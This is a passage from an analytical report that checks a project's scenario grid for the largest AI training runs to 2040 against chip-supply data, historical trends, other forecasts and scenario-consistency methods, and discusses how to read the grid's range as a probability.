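| 2026 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | Under 10²⁶ for most Claude models; about 3 × 10²⁶ for the frontier (Sharma) |

### Chips and money

The supply half of the model, by contrast, makes the stock of compute too low. The base case in *Supply Capacity Model* has 8.62 million H100-equivalents in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation at the end of that year, 1.4 to 1.9 times as many.

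Most of this error disappears when the model converts chips into FLOP, because a second error roughly cancels it, partly by luck. The model multiplies the stock by all the seconds in a year, as if every chip had been running since 1 January. But the stock roughly tripled during 2025, so many of the chips in place in December had worked for only a few months. If the operating stock grew steadily from a third of its final size, it averaged 7.3 to 9.7 million chips over the year, and the model's 8.62 million is in the middle of that range. At the model's utilisation of 39%, the average stock would deliver 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with the published base-case total of 1.05 × 10²⁹.

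By 2026 the base case is falling behind Epoch AI's expectations. It assumes capex of $500 billion for the year, while Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach $1 trillion on an annualised basis, which is the spending rate at the time extended over a full year. The calendar-year total could be somewhat lower. Money is the binding constraint in the base case. Spending $1 trillion in 2026 would raise cumulative spending since 2024 from $1.06 trillion to $1.56 trillion, and the money ceiling by almost half. In practice, some of the extra money would have gone to higher prices because chips were scarce.

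Data on chip sales also point to faster growth than in the base case, where the stock grows 2.1-fold from 2025 to 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the peak capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of those years, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If the operating stock grows at that pace throughout 2026, it will average 20 to 27 million H100-equivalents, compared with 18.1 million in the base case. The capex-rich scenario has 29% more usable compute than the base case in 2026, for a total of about 23 million H100-equivalents, which is within that range. So far, this scenario, which the project presents as the optimistic one, fits the data better than the base case.

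Counting peak operations also leaves out part of the growth. The same report covers Epoch AI's new index of how many requests a chip can serve at once in long agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with a lot of text in memory. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same period (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). Newer chips have much better memory and connections, which peak FLOP doesn't count. The index has its own problems, since Nvidia's GB300 chips reached only about half of their calculated rate in a test with the model Kimi K3. Peak operations are a reasonable unit for the size of training runs, but the supply scenarios probably understate recent growth in the compute available to serve users.

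### Which half of the model is wrong

2025 is the best year for splitting the error because it has both a measured chip stock and a known large run. The record for the run is Grok 4, and the record for usable compute is Epoch AI's operating stock, averaged over the year at 39% utilisation.

| 2025 | Base case | Record | Base case ÷ record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable compute in *Supply Capacity Model* | 1.05 × 10²⁹ | 0.9–1.2 × 10²⁹ | 0.9–1.2 |
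| Usable compute implied by *Allocation Layer* | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 0.9–1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.3–1.7 |
| Allocation multiplier | 3.1% | 0.4–0.6% | 5.5–7 |
| Largest run | 4.74 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 |

Most of the ninefold overshoot comes from the multiplier, and the rest comes from the mismatch between the two memos' totals for the middle years. The supply model is about right for 2025 and somewhat low for 2026, so correcting it would increase both the projected largest run and the overshoot. An undisclosed larger run could close part of the gap, but it would have to be around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to justify a multiplier of 3.1%.

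One plausible reason labs put less into a single run than the project assumed is that a bigger pretraining run has not been the only way to get a better model, or always the best one. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's later reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored only 137 to o3's 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, so the comparison shows only that labs could improve their models without larger pretraining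 runs. McCandlish similarly explains the low Claude figures by saying that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

The 2024 value is far too high, but this does not change the 2040 value, because the project chose the allocation inputs for 2030 and 2040 separately and interpolated between them. The error does distort the growth rate. Starting from Grok 4 in 2025, reaching the base combination's 2040 figure takes growth of 39% a year, compared with the project's 27.6%. Applying the project's growth rates to a real model therefore gives a 2040 figure far below the project's own.

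### The comparison with the historical trend

The project also compares its grid with history, and here too the starting level causes trouble. It fitted a trend to frontier training runs from 2018 to 2024, which gave growth of 5.97× a year. *Allocation Layer* extends that rate from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and overlays it on the sixteen paths. According to the memo, the trend reaches the upper edge of the grid around 2027–28 and climbs to about 10³⁷ by 2040, seven orders of magnitude above the highest combination. (Multiplying it out gives 2.6 × 10³⁷.)

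The trend line therefore starts about 140 times below the base combination. At 5.97× a year, it takes 2.8 years to make up a 140-fold gap even if the other path doesn't grow at all. The crossing date mostly measures this head start. The result changes with the starting point as follows, using the memo's figures for the grid:

| Trend at 5.97× a year starts from | Passes the base combination | Passes the capex-rich training race |
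|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ in 2024 (*Allocation Layer*) | 2028–2029 | 2028–2030 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025 (Grok 4) | 2026–2027 | Just after 2027 |
| 1.39 × 10²⁷ in 2024 (the base combination's own start) | By 2025 | By 2025 |

If the trend and the grid start from the same point, the trend exceeds every path within a year, because no path grows anywhere near sixfold in 2025. The first row also shows that the memo's date doesn't follow from its own numbers. In 2028 the trend is at 1.27 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still below the 1.83 × 10²⁸ that the capex-rich training race had reached a year earlier. The trend crosses the grid's lower edge in 2027–28, not its upper edge.

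The starting point also explains why the two memos disagree about the gap in 2040. *Supply Capacity Model* puts it at roughly ten orders of magnitude, and *Allocation Layer* puts it at seven. The gap is ten if the trend starts from the world's total usable compute in 2024, 3.97 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and is compared with the world's total in 2040. But the trend describes single training runs, so starting it there assumes that one run used every AI chip in the world in 2024.

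The trend is not a usable guide to 2040 from any starting point. Even from 10²⁵, it exceeds the base case's usable compute for the whole world by 2031, and by 2040 it is about 900,000 times the highest supply total in the grid. Epoch AI's slightly lower rate of 5× a year would reduce the 2040 figure to 1.5 × 10³⁶, which makes no practical difference. The memo offers three explanations for the gap: the trend was already slowing, the allocation assumptions may be too conservative, and supply limits the growth of single runs. The record since 2024 counts against the second explanation, at least for the early years, when the allocation assumptions were far too generous. Refitting the trend to models from 2022 onwards, as the memo also suggests, would be an improvement if the new line starts from a real model.

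### Trend-based scenarios for 2035

In a May 2026 paper, Sharma deliberately extrapolates trends, extending three growth rates to 2035 from a starting point of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. The "Current" rate, 3.51× a year, is the slope through twelve well-known models from 2012 to 2026. "Better" is a published estimate of 4.2× for the deep-learning era, and "Optimistic" is a round 10×. Sharma describes all three as conditional extrapolations and treats the last as a stress test, because it is physically infeasible unless chips become vastly more efficient.

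The supply model's total for the whole world in 2035 is 4.93 × 10³⁰ FLOP in the base case and 8.69 × 10³⁰ in the capex-rich scenario. Each of Sharma's scenarios gives one training run more than that:

| Scenario | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | Multiple of the base world total | Multiple of the capex-rich world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10³¹·⁴ (2.4 × 10³¹) | 5 | 3 |
| Better | 10³²·¹ (1.2 × 10³²) | 25 | 14 |
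| Optimistic | 10³⁵·⁵ (3 × 10³⁵) | 61,000 | 35,000 |

Sharma judges the first two scenarios feasible by 2035 if training energy rises 100- to 1,000-fold and efficiency improves about 100-fold in the first and 1,000-fold in the second. Leading chips have been getting about 40% more efficient each year, which compounds to only 21-fold over nine years. At that rate, the Current run would use about 330 terawatt-hours, a third of what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The paper's test also leaves out the number of chips. The Current run would need 1.6 billion H100-equivalents running for a year at 50% utilisation, but the base case has 430 million in 2035.

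The conclusion depends partly on the supply model, whose estimates may be too low. Europe 2031, the chip-based scenario with much faster growth, implies up to 65 times as much compute in 2031 as at the start of 2026. If its final growth rate in power (1.25-fold a year) and the 40% efficiency gains continued for four more years, the world would have 7 to 10 billion H100-equivalents in 2035. The Current run would then need 16% to 21% of them for the whole year. That is no longer arithmetically impossible, but Grok 4 took about half a percent of the world's usable compute in 2025, so the share would have to rise more than 30-fold in a decade. The Better run would need nearly all the chips even then.

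The two methods differ from each other by more than the range within either one. In 2035 the grid runs from 7.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with scarce chips and heavy inference to 4.2 × 10²⁹ with plentiful money and a training race, a 57-fold difference. Sharma's first two scenarios are five-fold apart. The Current scenario is about 580 times the grid's base combination, and the nearest ends of the two ranges are 58-fold apart.

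This happens because a range covers only the assumptions that its author varied. Sharma varied the growth rate but held it constant over time in every scenario. The project varied chips, money and shares, but growth slows in every combination. They disagree mainly about whether growth slows, and neither range reflects that disagreement. Anyone who looked at only one range would see a fairly narrow set of outcomes and no sign of the other.

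### How earlier compute forecasts have done

Forecasts of the world's chip supply have mostly been right or a little low. In April 2025, AI 2027 predicted that the stock would grow about 2.25-fold a year from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, which gives 18 million at the end of the year. Epoch AI later estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million by then. The stock then grew at a rate of 2.6-fold a year up to mid-2026, faster than forecast. If that continues, it will pass 100 million around September 2027, three months earlier than AI 2027 predicted.

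The low end of the range in Epoch AI's August 2024 study, 20 million H100-equivalents available for training in 2030, already looks too pessimistic. If training takes 40% of the world's compute, as AI 2027 assumes, 20 million chips for training require a total of 50 million. At 2.6-fold annual growth, sales will reach that level around the end of 2026, four years early. In that study, Epoch AI also wrongly expected power to run short first. In May 2026, it expected global compute to grow about as fast as in 2025, roughly threefold, but noted that spending trends suggested two- to threefold growth. The first measurement since then, 2.6-fold, is in that range.

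*Supply Capacity Model* is an exception in one respect, because its 2026 capex figure was out of date when the project published it. Its memos are dated 3 May 2026, and by 20 May Epoch AI was describing annual capex nearly twice as large.

Estimates of individual training runs have more often been too high. McCandlish said in December that outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic uses to train Claude, according to IT之家. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered an estimate for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000, and cut a forecast for the largest 2027 run from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Part of the second cut comes from counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones, so the correction for overestimating compute is smaller than fourfold.

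The trend forecasts for single runs are harder to judge because most developers keep the size of their runs secret. Applying Epoch AI's 2024 baseline of 4× to 5× growth a year to Grok 4 gives 2 × 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run of 2026. Nobody has disclosed a run of that size, and Anthropic evidently reached the frontier without one. In 2025, Epoch AI judged that companies could afford another one to two years of 5× growth, but did not predict that they would pursue it.

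Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold depend on these run sizes. Kumar and Manning predicted in April 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. The Claude disclosure doesn't contradict them, because a model well under 10²⁶ FLOP can still exceed 10²⁵. It matters a great deal for a threshold of 10²⁶, however. McCandlish warned that a rule based on 10²⁶ alone could miss highly capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

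Epoch AI's best-known claim from 2024, that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, is still open. Reaching that size from Grok 4 requires the largest run to grow 3.3× a year for five years. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown at the same rate since August 2024, doubling every seven months. If the largest run of 2026 was only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run would have to grow 5× a year for the remaining four years, and developers would have to use a growing share of their largest sites for single runs.

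## Whether supply and allocation can be varied independently

A full grid pairs every supply scenario with every allocation scenario, which assumes that the number of chips in the world has no effect on how companies use them. *Allocation Layer* lists this assumption among its known uncertainties, with the example of a chip shortage that forces labs to concentrate their compute because no large run would otherwise be possible. The project has not modelled any link between supply and allocation.

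If low supply tends to go with a low multiplier, the two effects compound, outcomes cluster in the extreme corners of the grid, and the spread stays at 120 or grows. If low supply tends to go with a high multiplier, the effects partly cancel, the extreme corners become unlikely, and the spread shrinks, possibly to as little as about 6. At least four mechanisms connect supply and allocation, and they don't all work in the same direction.

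### Scarce chips

A lab short of chips may serve paying users first, because cutting them off loses revenue at once, while a training run can wait. This fits events in early 2026, when chip rental prices rose about 30%, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. xAI gave up chips it could have used for its own models to a company with faster-growing demand. If scarce chips usually go to whoever has the most customers, low supply goes with a low multiplier and the spread widens.

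A lab could also respond to a chip shortage by pooling its chips into one run, which would narrow the spread. Falling behind on model quality loses customers too, and several medium-sized runs are harder to justify when chips are short. In the chip-constrained scenario, the world has 40% of the base case's compute in 2040. Raising concentration from 5% to 12.6% would keep the largest run at its base-case size. The project already considers that much pooling possible, since concentration reaches 15% in the training race.

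*Supply Capacity Model* leaves open who gets scarce chips when cloud companies, government programmes, frontier labs and inference customers compete for them, and *Allocation Layer* doesn't settle it either. The evidence from 2026 only weakly favours serving users first, because Anthropic can also train models on the chips it rents.

### Scarce data-centre space

When sites and grid connections are scarce, developers take whatever is available, so their chips are scattered over many small locations instead of in the connected clusters that a large run needs. *Allocation Layer* raises the possibility of tying contiguity to the supply scenario for this reason, but in the scenario grid it depends only on the allocation scenario.

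In the power- or data-centre-constrained scenario, packing efficiency falls to 0.65 by 2040. If contiguity fell in the same proportion, the smallest run in that row would drop from 7.97 × 10²⁷ to about 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, making it the lowest result in the grid and raising the spread from 120 to about 180. The true effect is probably smaller, because developers can train across several sites. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 included fast networks between distant data centres among the requirements for the largest runs.

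Connections between chips could also limit the labs that have plenty of space. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Epoch AI's economic model, cites an estimate that delays in moving data could severely limit training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Fourteen of the sixteen results for 2040 are above 10²⁸ FLOP, so a limit near that level would lower the highest results in the grid and narrow the spread.

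### Revenue from inference pays for later chips

Only the chips that serve users earn money, but they have to pay for all the others as well. If inference takes a share *s* of the chips, each inference chip must earn 1/*s* times its own cost for the industry to break even. *Supply Capacity Model* puts the cost of owning one H100-equivalent in 2040 at $4,550 a year in the base case, which gives the following:

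| Allocation scenario | Inference share, 2040 | Required earnings ÷ cost | Required earnings per inference chip a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-heavy | 78% | 1.3 | $5,800 |
| Base | 65% | 1.5 | $7,000 |
| Training race | 45% | 2.2 | $10,100 |

The calculation leaves out running costs and other sources of income, but it shows why the scenarios aren't equally easy to finance. In an inference-heavy world, revenue comfortably covers the chips and can pay for more, so a low multiplier leads to higher supply some years later. This narrows the spread only to a limited extent, because an inference-heavy world would need 3.5 times the base case's compute to match the base combination's largest run, which is twice the total in the capex-rich scenario.

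The effect also depends on what limits supply. Extra revenue raises supply when money is the limit, as in the base case until 2036, but it does much less when chips are the limit, because new factories take years to build.

In a training race, users would have to pay about 45% more per chip than under base allocation, or investors would have to cover the difference, which would be about $1.3 trillion a year in 2040 with base supply. Investors might cover it, since a race could attract money from companies and governments afraid of losing. A high multiplier would then go with high supply, making the top corner of the grid more likely. *AI Economy Timelines* describes a planned component that would feed revenue back into capex, but nobody has built it yet.

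### The ceiling on a lab's share

No share of the world's compute can exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, so they grow a third faster than the total:

**share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ**

The share reaches roughly 80% within five years and would hit 100% after about 5.6 years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. If four or five developers grow this fast instead of two, their combined share would reach 100% sooner. Long-term cloud contracts already commit much of the remaining compute, so the leaders may not be able to buy it.

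The speed of supply growth affects when the two labs reach the ceiling on their share. If the world's compute doubled each year while theirs still quadrupled, their share would double annually and reach the ceiling in 2.3 years. Slow supply growth therefore raises the leaders' share faster at first, which offsets some of the shortage. Once they reach the ceiling, their compute can't grow faster than the total, and a training run's share can rise further only if a lab puts a larger fraction of its own chips into it. The early offset and the later ceiling both narrow the spread of outcomes.

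The ceiling's 2040 multiplier assumes a training race in which a single run uses 3.24% of the world's compute. OpenAI put about 7% of its 2024 compute spending into all its final runs combined. A lab that put the same fraction of its compute into one run would need 46% of the world's compute to reach 3.24%. Leading labs with much smaller shares would have to put a much larger fraction of their compute into that run.

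### GATE makes both sides outcomes of one calculation

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, avoids the problem of independent assumptions by having no separate supply and allocation scenarios. It models a world economy run by a single imaginary planner who wants to maximise people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. At each moment, the planner makes two connected choices:

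- how much of the world's output to consume, and how much to invest in chips, in research on better hardware and software, and in other capital
- how much of the available compute to spend on training, and how much on inference for each task that AI can do

Training raises the fraction of labour tasks that AI can perform, and inference supplies the "digital workers" that do them. Their work adds to output, which allows more investment in compute. Revenue from inference therefore affects later supply, and the amount of supply affects how the planner divides it between training and inference. Chips become disproportionately expensive if the planner adds them too quickly, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

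Inference can also substitute for training within limits. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times as much inference compute performs like one trained with 10³¹ FLOP. A grid with fixed shares can't represent a lab that trains a smaller model and uses more inference to make up the difference.

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. World economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% a year while automation spreads. With default settings, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Actual AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

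GATE has optional frictions that bring its predicted investment closer to actual levels. Potlogea and Ho first assumed that investors capture only part of the benefits of AI research, which barely changed initial investment. When they also assumed a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. They suggest other reasons why actual investment is lower, such as expected regulation and the cost of robots, but can't say which matters most. They think the world may be investing too little, but it is at least as likely that the model leaves out something investors know about.

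GATE needs many more assumptions than the grid. To determine the value of a larger training run, it needs the compute required to automate all tasks, the path from today's automation to full automation, and how easily one kind of task can replace another. It also needs people's patience and aversion to risk, the returns to research, and the cost of rapid expansion. An error in any of these changes both supply and allocation, and is harder to trace than a wrong percentage in a table. Epoch AI's documentation describes the outputs as conditional forecasts rather than Epoch AI's own predictions, and recommends changing the settings slightly to check for errors in the optimisation.

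GATE also omits several of the links above. It has no competing labs, so it can't produce a training race or a ceiling on one lab's share. It puts all training compute into one continuously growing run, which is equivalent to setting the labs' share, concentration and contiguity to 100% in the grid. It therefore assumes away any variation in concentration, the input that widens the grid most. GATE is good evidence that money and allocation affect each other, but it can't be used to choose which cells of the grid to keep.

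### Tools for removing inconsistent combinations

A simpler approach is to keep the grid and remove the pairings that make no sense. Morphological analysis, a method for exploring problems with many non-numerical variables, does this through cross-consistency assessment, which Ritchey (2015) describes in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. Analysts list the variables and the possible values of each, then mark every pair of values as possible, possible but doubtful, or impossible. An impossible pair eliminates every scenario that contains it. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for instance, analysts had to reject the pairing of shelters in only the largest cities with equal shelter quality for everyone.

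Checking pairs of values takes fewer judgments than checking whole scenarios. Five variables with three or four values each can produce 768 scenarios but only 144 pairs. Ritchey (2022) estimates in *General Morphological Analysis* that the pair check typically removes 90% or even 99% of scenarios.

With only two variables, as in the compute grid, checking pairs saves no work because each pair is already a full scenario. The method becomes useful if analysts split the allocation scenarios into their four inputs. With four supply scenarios and three values for each input, they would check 102 pairs instead of 324 scenarios. Although the project treats supply and allocation as unrelated, its existing grid moves the four allocation inputs almost in lockstep. Splitting the inputs would expose that assumption, and analysts would have to justify it too.

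The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same method for AI scenarios in 2025. It started from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, and discarded inconsistent pairs and triplets of answers until about ten storylines remained. For example, it ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China without AI that speeds up AI research. However, it also dropped the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. Dropping plausible combinations is reasonable when choosing stories for policymakers, but it would bias a range of compute estimates.

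Cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, also account for the direction of influence. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or inhibits each state of every other variable, then add up the scores each state receives in a given scenario. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) defines a scenario as consistent if the chosen state of every variable has a total at least as high as that variable's other states.

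In this invented example, chip supply and allocation affect each other. Labs serve users first when chips are scarce, but an ample supply encourages them to race. Serving users in turn earns labs the money to buy more chips.

| Influence of | On scarce supply | On ample supply | On users first | On training race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce supply** | | | +2 | −2 |
| **Ample supply** | | | −2 | +2 |
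| **Users first** | −1 | +1 | | |
| **Training race** | +1 | −1 | | |

If scarce chips lead labs to serve users, no combination of supply and allocation is consistent. The revenue from users makes chips ample, ample chips start a race, and the race earns too little to sustain the supply, so chips become scarce again. If scarce chips lead to pooling instead, the signs in the first two rows flip and two combinations become stable: scarce chips with a race, and ample chips with users first. These pairings give a narrow spread. Which combinations are consistent therefore depends on a judgement about how labs ration chips, and that judgement has to come from outside the method.

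Climate researchers use models to test whether two scenario assumptions can be combined. *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research* (van Vuuren et al., 2014) sets out a matrix. One axis has pathways for society, covering population, the economy and technology, and the other has levels of radiative forcing, the extra energy the Earth retains because of emissions. For each cell, researchers use models of energy and the economy to calculate whether climate policy could bring that society's emissions to a level consistent with the forcing. Some cells are empty. Riahi and colleagues reported in 2017 that no model could reach the low level of 2.6 watts per square metre in a world of regional rivalry, and that only a society with rapid, fossil-fuelled growth reached 8.5.

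The same layout works for compute if the columns are training run sizes. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP in 2040 would take 3.5% of usable compute in the capex-rich scenario, 6% in the base case and about 15% in either constrained scenario. In the constrained scenarios, a lab with 30% of the world's compute would have to use half of its compute for the year on one model, so a run of that size probably wouldn't happen.

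### Which of the sixteen combinations look strained

Applying the four mechanisms to the 2040 grid gives this result. The check uses Ritchey's middle category, "possible but doubtful", because no combination is contradictory.

| | Inference-heavy | Base | Research acceleration | Training race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capex-rich** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits while investors keep paying |
| **Base** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Strained |
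| **Power- or data-centre-constrained** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Strained |
| **Chip-constrained** | Strained | Fits | Fits | Strained |

- **Base supply with a training race.** Money is the binding constraint until 2036, but the race needs more outside money than any other allocation scenario.
- **Scarce data-centre space with a training race.** The race assumes 95% contiguity, the highest value in the set, in the world where large sites are hardest to find.
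- **Scarce chips with a training race.** Rental prices are 50% to 80% higher than in the base case, according to *Supply Capacity Model*. At those prices, the largest run would cost about $85 billion to $100 billion, and the lab would have to turn away users who are willing to pay the same rates. This is plausible only if labs respond to scarcity by pooling.
- **Scarce chips with heavy inference.** Labs may well serve users first in a shortage. But this one lasts from 2027 to 2040, with high prices and 78% of chips earning revenue, and chip makers would have had time to build several generations of factories. It would need a separate cause, such as a war over Taiwan.

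Removing all four would only reduce the spread from 120 to 118. The capex-rich training race would still give the highest result, and the new lowest, from scarce data-centre space with heavy inference, is almost as low as the one it would replace. But no results would remain between 1.6 × 10²⁹ and 9.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The spread would fall substantially, to 20, only if the capex-rich training race were rejected as well. The largest run in that combination would cost about $270 billion in 2040 if chips rent for the base case's $5,000 a year. Whether to keep the combination depends on how long investors would fund a race ahead of revenue.

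There is a good case for keeping all sixteen pairings. Ritchey notes that scenario models of the distant future often exclude very little, because few long-term developments can be ruled out with confidence. The judgements above depend on contested links, and wrongly deleting a possible outcome is worse than keeping an unlikely one. For example, xAI built one of the largest clusters in the world with far less revenue than its rivals, which would have counted as strained under a strict funding test. Variance also splits cleanly between supply and allocation only if every pairing is present. Analysts can keep the strained pairings and label them.

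### Scenarios that change midway

Each combination pairs one supply scenario with one allocation scenario for all seventeen years, though *Allocation Layer* acknowledges that real constraints may shift during that time. The supply scenarios partly account for this, because the binding constraint changes at least once in each, but the allocation scenarios don't change in response.

This matters for the chip shortage mechanism because chips are the binding constraint in 2040 in three of the four supply scenarios, including the one with the most compute. Labs may therefore have to ration chips even when they are plentiful. If labs respond by serving users first, they would do so in the capex-rich scenario as well, which would make the top corner of the grid less likely.

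Switching allocation partway through is easy to calculate because each year's multiplier does not depend on earlier years. With base supply, if a training race lasts until 2030 and heavy inference follows, the largest run shrinks fourfold, from 7.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 to 2.0 × 10²⁸ in 2040, while total compute grows about ninefold. Labs sometimes use less compute than they did for an earlier model, as with GPT-5, but a decade of smaller runs would be strange. A gradual change is more believable than a sudden one, and past runs probably set some kind of floor for later ones.

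Supply in any year depends partly on earlier shipments, because chips last five or six years. Suppose chips are scarce until 2030 and the world then moves to the capex-rich path. If shipments jump to that path's level, supply catches up by about 2036 as the old stock retires. If total supply instead grows at the capex-rich rate from its low starting point, it reaches 8.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2040, half the base case. "Switching scenario" can mean either, and the two results for 2040 differ by a factor of 3.5.

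Switching between the listed scenarios keeps the 2040 result within the grid but multiplies the number of paths. Allowing one switch in 2030 turns 16 combinations into 256. Few of these deserve separate study, so it makes more sense to build a small number around specific events, as the Centre for Future Generations does in its storylines. In one group of these storylines, a major AI incident in 2028 slows the growth of training compute. In another storyline, growth speeds up in 2029 as developers build closed models to defend against AI-driven cyberattacks.

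Some methods generate paths systematically. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) adapts cross-impact balances to several periods. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels* runs many random simulations, each of which produces a linked sequence of scenarios. The invented example above could be run this way, with delays for factories and data centres added to each step. According to *GATE*, chip factories often take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. If the chips then last five or six years, a full cycle from scarcity to abundance and back could take about seven or eight years, a path that none of the sixteen combinations contains.

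## What a range of scenario outcomes says about probability

In the project's sixteen combinations, the largest training run of 2040 ranges from 7.84 × 10²⁷ to 9.38 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This range has no stated probability of containing the true value, so it is not a confidence interval. Readers can estimate that probability by making further assumptions, but the result depends heavily on which ones they make.

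### Why the range isn't a confidence interval

A pollster can give a margin of error because the people polled are a random sample, and statisticians can calculate how far a random sample is likely to be from the whole population. Nobody drew the sixteen combinations at random, so their range is not a margin of error. The project includes a training race because a race is one interesting possibility, and its inputs are default values not estimated from data.

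Readers who count combinations give them probabilities without meaning to. Six of the sixteen have a run above 10²⁹ FLOP in 2040, which looks like a 38% chance. That figure treats every combination as equally likely, and it changes with the way the project happened to divide up the possibilities:

| Allocation scenarios in the grid | Combinations above 10²⁹ FLOP | Apparent chance |
|---|---|---|
| The project's four | 6 of 16 | 38% |
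| Without the training race | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Training race split into two versions with the same inputs | 10 of 20 | 50% |

Readers who want to weight the scenarios should state their weights openly. Suppose someone gives the training race a 10% chance, base allocation 40%, research acceleration 20% and inference-heavy 30%, and considers the four supply scenarios equally likely. The chance of a run above 10²⁹ FLOP is then 25%. The training race contributes 10 percentage points because it passes that size in every supply scenario. Base allocation and research acceleration pass it only in the capex-rich supply scenario, which adds 15 points. These weights are invented, but other people can see them and disagree.

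Climate researchers have counted scenarios in the same way. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. Their developers called the six main ones "equally sound" but said this did not mean equally likely. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, found that many later users still counted scenarios or assumed that every value in the range was equally likely.

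A later climate scenario shows how large the error can be. In 2007, researchers chose a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 as their high case because it marked the top tenth of published scenarios. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, point out that this never implied a 10% chance, since the published scenarios weren't designed to be equally likely. They combined 10,000 emissions projections, based on expert judgement, with 1,001 versions of a simple climate model, and only about 0.5% of the resulting futures passed 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Part of the gap between 10% and 0.5% comes from changes since 2007, such as cheaper renewable energy, and not from treating a share of scenarios as a probability.

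Calling a combination "base" doesn't make it the most likely one. *Allocation Layer* recommends that later stages of the project carry forward a pessimistic floor, an optimistic ceiling and the base combination as the central case. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns against this format because users tend to ignore the top and bottom scenarios and treat the middle one as a confident projection. Many developers therefore provide an even number of scenarios. The project has four of each kind, but calling one of them "base" recreates the problem. There are also specific reasons to doubt that the base combination is central, including a 2024 multiplier several times higher than the record supports.

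Strictly speaking, no single combination has a meaningful probability. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in the slides *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* that probabilities apply to regions, not to lines. For example, it is sensible to estimate the chance that the largest run of 2040 falls between 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP, but the chance that it is exactly 6.93 × 10²⁸ FLOP is practically zero.

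### Turning the extremes into percentiles

To get a probability range out of the grid, one has to assume where its extremes lie in a distribution. Suppose that:

- the lowest and highest supply totals for 2040 are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so that there is a 10% chance of a lower total and a 10% chance of a higher one
- the same is true of the lowest and highest allocation multipliers
- both quantities are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal distribution
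- supply and allocation are independent

Nothing in the project's documents supports these percentiles, so the results below only show what would follow from them.

Like the split of the variance, the calculation uses base-10 logarithms:

1. The highest supply total is 4.4 times the lowest, and the highest multiplier is 27 times the lowest. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.643 and 1.431, which are the widths of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.
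2. The distance from the grid's lowest corner to its highest is the sum of the widths, 2.075. Converted back, this is a factor of about 120.
3. Widths of independent normal quantities combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The 80% range of the largest run is therefore √(0.643² + 1.431²) = √2.463 = 1.569 wide, which is a factor of about 37.
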